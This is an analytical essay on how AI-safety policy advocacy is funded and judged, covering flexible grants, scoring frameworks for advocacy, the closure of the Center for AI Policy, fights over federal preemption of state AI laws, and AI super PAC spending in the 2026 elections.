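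Flexible 501(c)(4) money is scarcer. When Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, turned down Green-Lowe's Center for AI Policy, it said it had an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups because "heightened sensitivities and less favorable tax treatment make donor dollars scarce". It did give Americans for Responsible Innovation $3 million in general support in August 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn finances, recommended about $1.6 million in general support for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in one of its rounds.

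Pooled funds, in which several donors let one manager choose the grants, are promoted for their speed. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) began in September 2023 under JueYan Zhang, a former hedge-fund manager, according to Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*. It has since raised more than $30 million and committed to more than 150 grants, according to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*. Manifund, a platform for small public grants, lists $4.6 million from the fund to 46 projects since 2024, an average of about $100,000 each.

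For comparison, an applicant to Coefficient Giving's AI governance programme could wait three weeks for an answer to a short expression of interest and three more for an answer to the full proposal, before the real investigation began. A legislature can substantially amend a bill in that time. A quick grant might pay for polling or a lawyer while the text can still be changed. Relationships with legislators take years to build, so AISTOF's speed mostly helps groups that already have them. Deciding quickly also leaves less time to find out whether an idea is bad. EA Funds, which has announced a similar fund for early projects, accepts that risk under the same hits-based approach as Open Philanthropy's.

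A coordination body such as Future Matters offers flexibility to many organisations at once. After Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that can break into computer networks by itself, dozens of AI-safety organisations separately worked out what had happened and what to say about it. Founders Pledge says this led to duplicated work, missed opportunities and contradictory public messages, and its grant to Future Matters is meant to prevent a repeat. The grant is about $2,300 for each of the 130 or so organisations involved, so it would pay for itself if it saved each of them about a week of one employee's time. Two of the groups that Future Matters runs came from other organisations that valued them but couldn't keep them going, which is decent evidence of demand.

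If nobody knows which response is right, some disagreement among the 130 organisations is useful, because otherwise they could all adopt the same mistaken one.

### How much money there is, and how little goes to policy

According to Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Coefficient Giving's roughly $1 billion for AI in 2026 should come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, with more from other donors Coefficient Giving advises. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a directory of funders, lists the next-largest totals for the year as $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, and $100 million from the Swiss non-profit Macroscopic. No other funder on the list exceeds $30 million. Coefficient Giving accounts for more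 than half of the list's total of about $1.8 billion.

These numbers are rough. The bulletin estimated Longview's total by doubling the amount Longview had moved in the first half of the year, and some grants may be counted twice because funders give through each other. The numbers also cover all of AI safety, including technical research, with no separate figure for advocacy.

One estimate of the policy share that has circulated among donors is unreliable. Someone searched the public grant list of Coefficient Giving's AI fund for the word "policy" and concluded that only three of its 158 grants in 2025 were for policy work: one each to the RAND Corporation, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Training for Good, the last for a policy fellowship. A reader quickly named five more policy-related grants above $1 million, including ones to the Centre for the Governance of AI and the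 Center for a New American Security, and the person who did the count conceded that the method was not robust. The total of 158 is also doubtful, because the fund's page describes its list as "featured grants". The bulletin's count for the same year, which includes a second Coefficient Giving fund, was 226 grants worth about $400 million.

The figure of three is certainly too low, so it is wrong to quote it as the policy share. The narrower claim that still stands is that, as far as the person who made the count knew, every recipient on the reader's list was a 501(c)(3), and the search found no large 501(c)(4) grant after the one to Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2024.

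### Judging a group that has no fixed plan

General support for an advocacy group is harder to judge than funding for a well-baby clinic, where the funder can count the babies it serves. The advocacy group has promised no deliverable to check, and the eventual result may be weak evidence of how good the group was.

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt (2011), in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, illustrate the problem with two American campaigns. Advocates of health-care reform spent decades and hundreds of millions of dollars on research, coalitions, talks with small businesses and grassroots pressure on key legislators. Advocates of cap-and-trade, a scheme to limit carbon emissions through tradable permits, did much the same for more than a decade. They had well-funded groups behind a single plan, support from large companies and an Oscar-winning film featuring a former vice president.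 Congress passed health reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been "mainly a function of dumb luck". If they're right, the health campaign's success is weak evidence that funders should copy its tactics.

They also distrust interim milestones. A funder that can't wait ten years for a federal law might ask for a state law first, or for a certain number of co-sponsors. But a small early win can convince politicians that they've dealt with the problem, exhaust the campaigners and mobilize the opposition. Tactics also become less effective once opponents learn to counter them or, as with flooding Congress with phone calls, once everyone uses them.

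They advise funders to practise spread betting, which means backing many different organisations and strategies, including odd ones, and to judge the return on the whole portfolio over the longest feasible period. A grant may have been a sensible bet even if nothing has changed on its issue for years. They also advise funders to keep watching after a law passes. Congress's 1986 tax reform looked like a triumph but gradually unravelled, whereas airline deregulation created interests that defended it.

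Judging a funder by its portfolio is only informative if the portfolio contains many grants. Suppose that an average funder picks winners 10% of the time and an excellent one 20% of the time, and that each makes 20 independent grants. The average funder can expect two wins and the excellent one four. But the average funder has a 13% chance of getting four or more, and the excellent one has a 21% chance of getting two or fewer. Telling them apart would be even harder in AI policy, because the grants' outcomes aren't independent. A federal law that preempted state rules, for example, could undo several successes at once. Teles and Schmitt themselves say that it's nearly impossible to tell which organisation caused a win, so someone still has to decide which wins to count in the portfolio.

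Teles and Schmitt are more convincing when they suggest judging advocates instead of particular acts of advocacy. They look for strategic capacity, an organisation's ability to notice political changes early, understand its opponents and adapt. This suits flexible funding, since the success of a general-support grant depends on that ability. A funder can look at how a group behaved when its last plan failed. It can also find out whom the group hires, whether its staff go on to better jobs elsewhere (which Teles and Schmitt count in its favour), and whether officials and other advocates listen to it.

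The evaluator has to be an insider to collect this information, because competitors for the same money disparage each other, friends praise each other too much, and everyone exaggerates their own importance. Teles and Schmitt compare a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who learns even from sources she knows are lying. They admire the conservative foundations whose staff read what their grantees wrote instead of demanding reports full of metrics.

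Trained judgement is only as good as the person using it, and an outsider can't easily check either the method or the person. A programme officer who funds old friends and one with excellent political instincts would both say they use trained judgement.

### The case for writing down scores

Ivan Barkhorn, Nathan Huttner and Jason Blau of the consultancy Redstone Strategy Group replied directly in the same magazine with *Assessing Advocacy* (2013). They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that experts develop reliable intuition only in fairly regular environments where they get plenty of practice. Unlike chess, campaigns that take years and never repeat don't meet those conditions. An advocate who has just won with an advertising campaign will probably think every campaign needs one.

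Their remedy is a list of nine conditions, each of which the funder scores from 1 ("not at all" present) to 5 ("fully" present). The conditions belong to three stages:

- To get onto the agenda, a policy needs a functioning legislature or agency, an open policy window and a feasible solution.
- To pass, it needs a flexible plan, a strong campaign leader, influential allies, an active public and powerful champions on the inside.
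- To work afterwards, it needs an institution that is willing and able to carry it out.

The funder averages the scores within each stage to estimate the chance of clearing it, then multiplies the chances for the remaining stages. It does this twice, without the campaign and with it, and the difference between the two results is the campaign's contribution. The funder then multiplies that difference by the policy's benefit and divides by the cost to get the return on the grant.

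For example, a hypothetical state bill on AI audits might have average scores of 4, 3 and 4 for its three stages. If the funder treats a score of 1 as no chance, 5 as certainty and the rest as evenly spaced in between, the chances are 75%, 50% and 75%, and the bill has a 28% chance of becoming a working law (0.75 × 0.5 × 0.75). A campaign that would raise the middle average from 3 to 4 would increase that chance to 42%, a gain of 14 percentage points.

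Multiplying the stages makes sense, because a brilliant campaign can't make up for a law that no agency can enforce. Averaging the scores within a stage is harder to justify. A bill with a perfect plan, leader, coalition and public support but no champion in the legislature would probably fail, yet its scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1 would average 4.2, which becomes an 80% chance of passing.

Barkhorn, Huttner and Blau report that the framework has been useful. The Western Energy Project used it during a campaign to limit oil-shale leases on public land, and estimated that its involvement had raised the chance of success from about one in five to about one in two. While updating its scores, it noticed that the officials it was courting lacked the authority to make the change, and began looking for officials who had it. I put more weight on that discovery than on the percentages. The consultants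 also estimated the contribution of non-profits to the 2009 law that protected 1.2 million acres of the Wyoming Range from drilling at around 60%, but they did so after the campaign had won. They don't compare earlier forecasts with results, and the framework is their own firm's product.

The framework also requires a specific policy to score, which a flexible grantee doesn't have. The funder could still give the framework to the grantee to use. A group choosing between a California bill and a New York rule could score both, and the funder could later read the scores to understand the group's reasoning.

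Green-Lowe wants AI-safety funders to do much more of this. For five years he helped run competitions for homelessness grants in about 30 counties, using written rubrics required by federal law. A rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing the apartments it had promised, up to 3 for getting clients health insurance and up to 2 for raising their incomes. The organisers published the scores so that everyone could see who had won and why. When his own group applied to the main AI-safety funders, he received no such breakdown. Open Philanthropy cited doubts about the group's "political aptitudes" in its rejection but didn't explain what those were or how anyone had measured them. The Long-Term Future Fund's reviewers did rate each grant from −5 to +5, and the fund approved those that averaged above 2.9 at the time, but the reviewers had no common criteria for choosing a rating.

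Green-Lowe is not a neutral witness, because those refusals helped to close his organisation, but he quotes the letters in full. He wants funders to count outputs such as meetings, papers and laws per dollar, add points for quality, and explain any decision that overrules the total. One grantmaker told him that groups would respond by holding pointless meetings. He answered that restaurant inspections continue even though owners know what is on the checklist, and that funders can also score the quality of meetings.

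The analogy doesn't quite work. An inspector knows that clean kitchens make people less ill, and a housing official can see who has an apartment. Green-Lowe himself points out that AI-governance funders get almost no such feedback, because the catastrophe either happens or it doesn't. Awarding points for meetings with congressional staff would also soon make a flexible grant inflexible, because it would reward a group for staying in Washington when it should have moved to California.

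But he is right that a funder who writes nothing down can't learn from its mistakes, and the two approaches are easier to combine than either side suggests. A funder could score strategic capacity directly, using written questions such as what the group gave up after its last defeat and how long that took. It could also record predictions before making the grant, as Longview says it already does for the grants it recommends. A reviewer who writes "70% likely to find a sponsor for a new bill within a year" will at least find out how often such predictions come true.

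### How often lobbying and unrestricted gifts succeed

Reviewers making such predictions need a base rate, and *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, provides a fairly good one. The researchers followed 98 issues in Washington under Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush. They drew lobbyists at random from disclosure records, with more active lobbyists more likely to be chosen, and asked each about the issue they had worked on most recently, so the sample wasn't limited to famous fights. They then interviewed more than 300 people on all sides. On about 60% of the issues, policy didn't change. When it did, the change was more often large than small. The resources of the two sides explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

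Money may still matter despite that last number. Rich and poor groups often ended up on the same side, which evened out the totals, and existing policy already reflected who had won earlier policy fights. The sample also left out issues that no lobbyist was working on, which would have excluded frontier AI for most of its history, and it describes Congress as it was a quarter of a century ago.

The study is still useful to funders of AI advocacy because it found that the side defending the status quo usually wins. A funder should expect a group to succeed much more often when defending California's existing law against a preemption bill than when asking Congress for a new licensing law. General support lets the group switch quickly from one to the other. Scoring grantees by the number of laws passed would give them no credit for a successful defence, which leaves the law unchanged.

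The best-known evidence on unrestricted gifts comes from studies of the writer MacKenzie Scott's giving. Since 2020 she has given billions of dollars to non-profits with almost no conditions. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a research group that studies foundations, has followed the recipients over three years. For its first report, *Giving Big* (2022), it surveyed 277 of them and interviewed the leaders of 40. The median gift was $5 million, compared with about $100,000 for a typical grant from a large foundation. The researchers found little sign that groups expanded too fast and then collapsed when the money ran out, as critics had feared. In the third report, in 2025, roughly nine in ten recipients said the gift had strengthened their long-term finances.

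The recipients' favourable reports are unsurprising, since they had just received $5 million and might want donors to give more. Scott's advisers had also chosen organisations that already looked strong, so the recipients might have done well anyway. A bigger problem is that the gifts were both unrestricted and about fifty times the usual size. Nobody gave comparable groups $5 million in restricted grants, so the effect of flexibility can't be separated from the effect of size. Most of the recipients also provide services or work in education, health and similar fields, where doing more of the same is usually a good use of money. The surveys do make it less worrying that groups might be unable to handle general support, but they don't show whether an advocacy group with unrestricted money will choose the right bill.

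### Too few people to do the judging

If good advocacy funding depends on trained judgement, it needs skilled grantmakers, and in 2026 funders were short of them. Muehlhauser wrote in May that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He said that when the organisation fails to fill a post, the money that person would have directed usually goes unspent for another year. Coefficient Giving had just extended its application deadline because too few people had applied.

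The *AI safety funder bulletin* shows that funders have few staff for the amount they give. Coefficient Giving has about 70 people working on AI safety, or one for every $14 million it expects to give in 2026. Longview has 13, or one for every $27 million, the OpenAI Foundation has two for $250 million, and one person runs AISTOF.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has served as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted the shortage. He replied that he could name five organisations able to absorb another $10 million each right away. The fund brings in people for a month or two, and they give out millions of dollars based on common sense. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do it too, and if it does harm, the fund should stop. Muehlhauser said a good group might still be short of money because it was looking for other funders to reduce its dependence,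 was worth funding but not above the going threshold, or was waiting in the queue. He added that much of the new staff's time would go into finding gaps and recruiting founders to fill them, which is far slower than answering applications.

Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, estimated that the field had about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker, and wondered how that could be too few grantmakers. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that the relevant number was how many people could be working in the field if funded. Both have a point. That ratio seems ample for renewing grants to well-known research groups, but starting a new advocacy group in a state capital where the funder knows nobody probably takes much more of a grantmaker's time.

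This second job is the one that requires the kind of evaluator Teles and Schmitt describe, someone who has watched the same people for years and has contacts who trust her. Muehlhauser says recent graduates have done well as generalist grantmakers at Coefficient Giving. They may be able to assess a research proposal, but they are unlikely to know which committee chairs keep their promises. Green-Lowe looked up the staff of five large AI-safety funders in 2025 and found almost nobody who had worked as a grantmaker outside the effective altruism movement, the community of donors and researchers from which most of these funders grew. He urged the funders to hire experienced political advocates, many of whom were out of work in Washington at the time. By the summer of 2026, Coefficient Giving was advertising for people based in Washington to work on US AI policy.

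Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, wrote in June that, as far as he could tell, AI-safety funders were investigating grants less rigorously than they had a year earlier.

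## What AI-safety advocacy groups did when the political openings moved

The Center for AI Policy had most of the freedom that flexible funding is meant to give. It was a 501(c)(4), so it could lobby on any bill in any legislature, and its early donors asked few questions. According to its director, Green-Lowe, several of them wrote six-figure cheques in 2024 after a half-hour video call. By May 2025 it had enough money left for about a month. It was still pursuing its original goal when it closed that year.

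### One federal law

Four volunteers with no political experience launched the group in June 2023 to seek a federal law strong enough to change how AI companies behave. Green-Lowe thinks the AI-safety movement had arguably just wasted an opening. Warnings from AI scientists and company heads had alarmed Congress that spring, but nobody had a bill ready or the contacts to promote one. He wanted to have both in place for the next opening. By 2025 the group was promoting compulsory private audits of the most advanced models, with a small government office that could block a release if the audit was inadequate.

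He chose Congress because it rarely repeals its own laws, whereas a president can cancel a predecessor's order and Congress can override a state. He also doubted that states could stand up to the companies. Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, compared with $20 million for the whole civil division of California's justice department.

In just under two years the group held 406 meetings with congressional staff. Three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, though none of those bills passed. It needed at least $1.6 million a year for a staff of ten, including two lobbyists who covered 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees.

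The group adapted its work in Washington. In April 2025, three months after Trump took office, it rewrote its model bill to appeal to Republicans, with more private auditing and less bureaucracy. It also endorsed about a dozen milder bills and submitted fifteen proposals for the annual defence and spending bills. But it didn't shift its work to the states, where governors signed SB 53 and the RAISE Act later that year.

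Moving might not have helped. Encode and the Secure AI Project were already working on the California bill, and lobbyists whose expertise was in Congress might have added little. Green-Lowe's fear that Washington would override the states was also reasonable, since the House voted to do so in the month he was appealing for money.

One of several explanations for the group's closure is a hostile Congress. Congress passed unusually few laws in 2023 and 2024, so the group had no victory to show donors. Other groups lobbied the same Congress and survived, but the hostility may have contributed indirectly, because some funders told Green-Lowe that politics no longer looked like an effective way to make AI safer.

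The group also made mistakes. It hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them and lost much of its founding team early on. Until October 2024, Green-Lowe wrote all the funding applications himself while managing the staff and drafting the model bill.

Green-Lowe mostly blames the funders. He failed to get money from eight institutions and individual donors in 2025, and his group's funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy had funded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) the year before, so a general dislike of lobbying groups can't fully explain the shortfall. But ARI was asking for milder policies, so the grant could mean either that funders thought ARI was the better group or that they were uncomfortable with his group's demand for binding law.

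Whatever the cause, the group's freedom to change direction was worth little by then. It had $150,000 in the bank and spent $133,000 a month, so it couldn't have waited for the next opening in any legislature. The option-value formula omits the risk of running out of money because it assumes the recipient will still exist when it's time to choose.

### Defending state laws

The House vote was on a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Republicans had put into a large tax and spending bill. Fortune (2025) reported that Ted Cruz of Texas had suggested a ten-year "learning period" for AI at a Senate hearing that month. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wasn't sure what that meant but liked the idea of one light federal approach. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

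The fight was harder than the vote count makes it look. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who was mainly worried about children and musicians, had agreed to a five-year version with Cruz and abandoned it only the day before the vote. Even Cruz then voted for removal. Republican governors and state attorneys general from both parties had also objected, so AI-safety groups can claim at most part of the credit.

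ARI had to change direction to join in. Green-Lowe had described federal funding for voluntary standards at NIST as one of ARI's central topics that spring, but by the summer ARI was defending the states' right to regulate. Encode had to change less because it was already sponsoring a state bill.

General support was useful here. The Senate voted on the moratorium less than two months after it appeared in a House committee, so a group that had to apply to Coefficient Giving for a new grant would probably have missed the vote. A grant restricted to advocacy on NIST's budget couldn't have paid for work on the moratorium.

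Republican leaders soon revived preemption, trying to attach it to the annual defence bill late in 2025, but gave up. Trump then signed his December order against state AI laws, but it couldn't repeal them. WLF (2026), a pro-business legal foundation, concluded that preemption would still need a bipartisan compromise. ARI kept organising against preemption and publicised a letter from 280 state lawmakers in 43 states, 103 of them Republicans.

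These wins are weaker evidence of skill than they look, because after July 2025 the defenders of state laws had the usual advantage of defending the status quo.

### The deal ARI turned down

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In return, according to Anton Leicht's *The Flood*, Congress would have enacted a more enforceable version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI and given CAISI more money and authority. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, though industry, labour and civil-society groups opposed it.

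ARI rejected the draft immediately. In May, before the draft came out, ARI, Encode, Public Citizen and others had started a petition in Massachusetts against preemption. ARI began running ads against Trahan's position the week the draft was released. She was a sensible target because, according to LawAI, a legal think tank, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to work with. A 501(c)(4) with general support funding can do all this without asking a funder for approval.

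Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks ARI and its allies were too quick to refuse. In his view, they bet that public concern about AI would keep growing and that a later deal would therefore be better. They also bet on a very broad alliance against the 2025 moratorium, including child-safety groups, unions and right-wing populists. Most of its members would never trade away state laws for narrow rules on catastrophic risk. He complains that ARI's ads linked preemption to murders and school shootings and hardly mentioned the safety provisions. A politician who cares about AI safety but disagrees with the alliance on other issues may conclude that proposing a compromise isn't worth the trouble.

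He admits that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway, so the rejection probably did little immediate harm. His evidence of lasting harm is weak, since he doesn't name any politician who kept quiet because of the ads.

ARI had given its reasons before Leicht wrote. MacKenzie warned that the draft would freeze state laws protecting children, workers and consumers. According to a report carried by ArcaMax, ARI's president, Brad Carson, said the draft would turn the current floor on state AI legislation "into a federal ceiling". He also argued that Congress had many ways to pass AI safeguards without overriding the states.

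Part of the dispute is about drafting. Opponents of the provision, a freeze on rules for developing models, expected technology companies to use its broad wording in court against laws it wasn't aimed at, such as child-safety laws. Congress could narrow the wording. LawAI wanted to repair the draft for this sort of reason, and the safety-focused Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk while opposing the preemption. ARI could have taken a similar position, but that would have been awkward because it had campaigned against preemption before the text was public.

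In July, House members introduced a separate bill containing the draft's audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*), which gives some support to Carson's claim about other routes. The bet on growing public concern also looks good so far. By October, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, considered preemption without an equivalent federal standard politically untenable. But the Obernolte-Trahan draft did include a federal standard, and ARI's strategy only works if a later Congress passes something better. The delay is a serious drawback for anyone who expects dangerous systems within two or three years.

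ARI's history shows that a group with flexible funding can still lose much of its freedom to manoeuvre. General support let it move quickly to defend state laws. It won that fight by making allies, and its promises to them then made it hard to accept a federal deal. A funder can't release a group from such promises by leaving its grant unrestricted.

### Leicht's case for more groups

Leicht thinks any one organisation has to commit to one approach, so he doesn't ask ARI to behave differently. He thinks the problem is that there are too few organisations. Washington has only a handful of AI-safety advocacy groups, and most of them use similar tactics. When Anthropic wanted a political group to support, it found few 501(c)(4)s with experienced leaders. Groups that get early funding build a track record, which brings them more funding.

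He expects this to matter more once employees of AI companies become rich when their companies go public. These employees' views differ widely. Some want to nationalise the leading companies, while others trust the companies to be responsible stewards. If all their money flows through two or three groups, opponents can easily identify it and raise money against it. He would prefer "uncorrelated bets", such as a national-security group that Republican hawks would listen to, alongside groups that want to pause AI development.

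This is close to the spread betting that Teles and Schmitt recommend, and contradicts Segerie, who wants everyone to make the same demand. They disagree partly because Segerie is more confident about what to ask for. Leicht says he would rather safety groups fight each other in Congress than agree on "weakly-held beliefs", because a united movement might get a bad law passed.

Supporters of a united movement reply that Democrats will drive technology regulation and can't win majorities while opposing unions, child-safety groups and public opinion, so they think a separate group for free-market Republicans would waste money. Leicht answers that Senate rules will require 60 votes for any AI bill, which neither party is likely to have alone. But he accepts that new groups need time to hire trusted people and test their messages, so a donor can't create a range of groups in the week a bill appears.

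### The move into elections

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million to support candidates who wanted light regulation of AI and a single set of national rules. Its largest donors were the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave another $25 million. That November it promised to stop Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, from winning a seat in Congress.

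Supporters of regulation responded within months. Public First, which Carson also helps lead, began backing candidates of both parties who favoured stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First's 501(c)(4) arm $40 million, according to Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026). Guardrails Alliance, founded by Democratic organisers with money from technology workers, moved even faster. In July 2026, when it had just launched, its super PAC had nearly $400,000, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). By mid-October the group had raised $11.7 million, including money raised by its 501(c)(4).

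Charitable grants, however flexible, couldn't legally have paid for this. The money came from individuals and a company, through 501(c)(4)s and super PACs. In one quarter, Public First's 501(c)(4) gave nearly $10 million to one of its super PACs. So donors who could only give through private foundations had no part in one of the field's fastest changes of strategy.

*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) put spending by AI-safety groups and donors at $48 million for the 2026 cycle. The figure is somewhat imprecise because it includes researchers' personal donations and mixes money raised with money spent. It also combines groups with different aims. Public First is concerned about catastrophes, while Gage classes Guardrails Alliance as populist because it focuses mainly on who controls AI and wants to make the industry's money a political liability. Using federal records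 up to November 6, Gage counted $44.4 million for super PACs on the AI-safety side and $27.9 million for the industry's.

Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who gave to candidates of both parties, told Curi that he wanted to prevent a repeat of 2024, when cryptocurrency money had outsized influence on most candidates' positions. Donors like him wanted politicians to stay willing to talk about AI at all, and had no particular bill in mind. That goal works fairly well when it is unclear whether a policy would help or harm, because it leaves the choice of policy until later.

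### Bores and the June primary

The most expensive test was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, roughly a third of Gage's total for its side over the whole cycle. Fortune (2026) put the total from pro-safety super PACs at $19 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39%.

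Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the industry attacked him, and that the backlash carried him to within a few thousand votes of victory. That may be right, but the $19 million of support for Bores could also explain his rise. The result wasn't much of a victory for the industry either. Lasher, who won the seat without either network's backing, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

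Spending $15 million on one candidate also meant that the money could not be used for other opportunities. If Bores had won, the movement would have had a well-informed ally in Congress for years. He lost, although the race may have persuaded other politicians that supporters of regulation would defend them.

### The November results

CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, with two primaries still to be held, and that Public First had lost only one of its 11 races, the one in which it backed Bores. Super PACs can achieve high win rates by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the cryptocurrency network Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

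Contested races in November are therefore more informative. Here are five, with spending and vote shares mostly from Sataua (2026), *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. Some counts were incomplete.

| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Industry groups: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R); Guardrails Alliance opposed him | Flint lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
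| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future backed Laurie Buckhout (R); Guardrails Alliance opposed her | Buckhout lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Florida, 25th district | Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R); Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Singer lost, 46.4% to 51.5% |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

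Supporters of regulation appeared to do well in the general election. All five candidates whom Guardrails Alliance opposed lost, and the four Democrats Gage lists for Public First won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. But four of the five Republicans she lists for Public First lost.

That split suggests that party mattered much more than AI money. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won control of Congress. Gage names 15 races for the three networks. Democrats won all twelve that remain after excluding Nebraska, where Ricketts faced an independent, and two safely Democratic seats in California. In Florida, Public First backed a Republican and lost, despite outspending Leading the Future by more than three to one.

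Other spending makes it even harder to credit these groups. Guardrails Alliance counts the defeat of Senator Jon Husted of Ohio among its successes, but the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million on Husted's side of that race and lost. In Nebraska, the same industry spent almost $13.5 million against Ricketts's opponent, about fifty times what Public First spent on Ricketts.

Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, is the exception, because a Democratic wave can't explain a Democrat's defeat. The group is more likely to have affected his race than the others, although incumbents lose for many reasons.

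Public anger about AI was growing before most of this money arrived. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reported that candidates of both parties were already winning votes in local races by campaigning against AI or its growth. In 2026 voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races with advertising about holding technology companies to account, and estimated that the ads cost up to $60 million, more than the safety groups spent. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies, so it has an interest in a high count. Many of the ads were also about electricity bills and political favours rather than dangerous models.

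The ads are still relevant to what Eliosoff wanted, because frightened candidates don't run them. Calvin said in Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* that politicians no longer seemed particularly afraid of Leading the Future. He works for one of the network's opponents, but the network's behaviour fits his account. Brockman withdrew a planned second $25 million after a revolt by OpenAI staff, and the network ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent. It even spent $200,000 on a Republican who had co-sponsored an "AI Kill Switch Act". It had plenty of money to redirect, but its main policy had become unpopular and some of its donors had become nervous.

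Earlier in the year, by contrast, Leicht thought heavy spending by both sides was leading some candidates to avoid AI altogether and congressional leaders to advise members against taking a position. Both accounts could be true, since it's politically much safer to criticise a data centre than to propose rules for frontier models.

Public First had supported Republicans because it wants AI safety to be a bipartisan issue, but most of those candidates lost. Guardrails Alliance had more success by punishing candidates, most of them Republicans, though some Democrats had warned that its attacks on members of their party could help elect Republicans less inclined to regulate. A federal AI law will still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

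## The case for having people in place before a decision opens

Green-Lowe's complaint that the AI-safety movement was unprepared when Congress took an interest in 2023 also supports placing people in government early. A donor can supply money within weeks, and a good lawyer can draft a bill in a few more weeks, but building contacts takes years.

### Policy windows and "AI crunch time"

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists who worked on health and transport, then wrote the standard account of why timing matters in policy, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He describes three processes that mostly run separately. Problems get attention when a disaster happens or a statistic gets worse. Specialists develop proposals, often for years and without any particular disaster in mind. Politics changes with elections, new appointments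 and the public mood. A big change in policy becomes likely only when someone connects all three, and the policy window is usually short. It closes when the news moves on, when a sympathetic official leaves, or when politicians feel they have done enough.

Few people can write a workable proposal from nothing in that time, which favours advocates who already have one and are waiting for a problem that fits it. Kingdon also found that presidents, party leaders and other prominent politicians largely decide which subjects get attention, while staff, civil servants and researchers work out the options. People who arrive through a fellowship nearly always join the staff. If Kingdon is right, they might change what a law contains but could do little to make Congress want one.

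Muehlhauser's "AI crunch time", described in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, is a much longer period of 1 to 20 years in which governments and companies might make the decisions that most affect how transformative AI turns out. He guessed that if it comes before 2100, it will most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He expected many of the key decisions to fall to technology and national-security officials in the United States, China and a few other countries, and to AI companies with very large computing resources. He thought a few chip companies might matter too.

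He couldn't say in 2021 which policies those officials should adopt, so he suggested "building credibility both deserved and perceived over many years of dedicated service". Someone who did that could act once the answers were clearer, and might by then have the authority to hire others. They would also understand the constraints officials face, which could help them judge whether a policy would do good or harm, since its effects depend partly on how an agency would carry it out.

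That advice assumes there is plenty of time. A graduate who followed it in 2021 and needed a decade to become senior would be ready in 2031. That would be soon enough if Muehlhauser's guesses are right. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic whom Hashim and Irwin quote, now thinks AI systems will more likely than not become able to build their own successors in 2027. If Clark is right, the officials who matter already work in government or will arrive within months. Muehlhauser also warned that many of the most important decisions might come before crunch time begins.

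### Prepared texts and people in office

*The Pre-Positioning Problem*, by the blogger gabsherm, argues that existing proposals, relationships and people whom officials already trust determine almost everything in the laws Congress passes after a crisis. A donor needs to know how much each contributes, because a model bill costs far less to fund than a career and stays available after its authors have left. The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025, but *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) still mentions its model bill among the ambitious texts that advocates could have ready for a serious AI accident.

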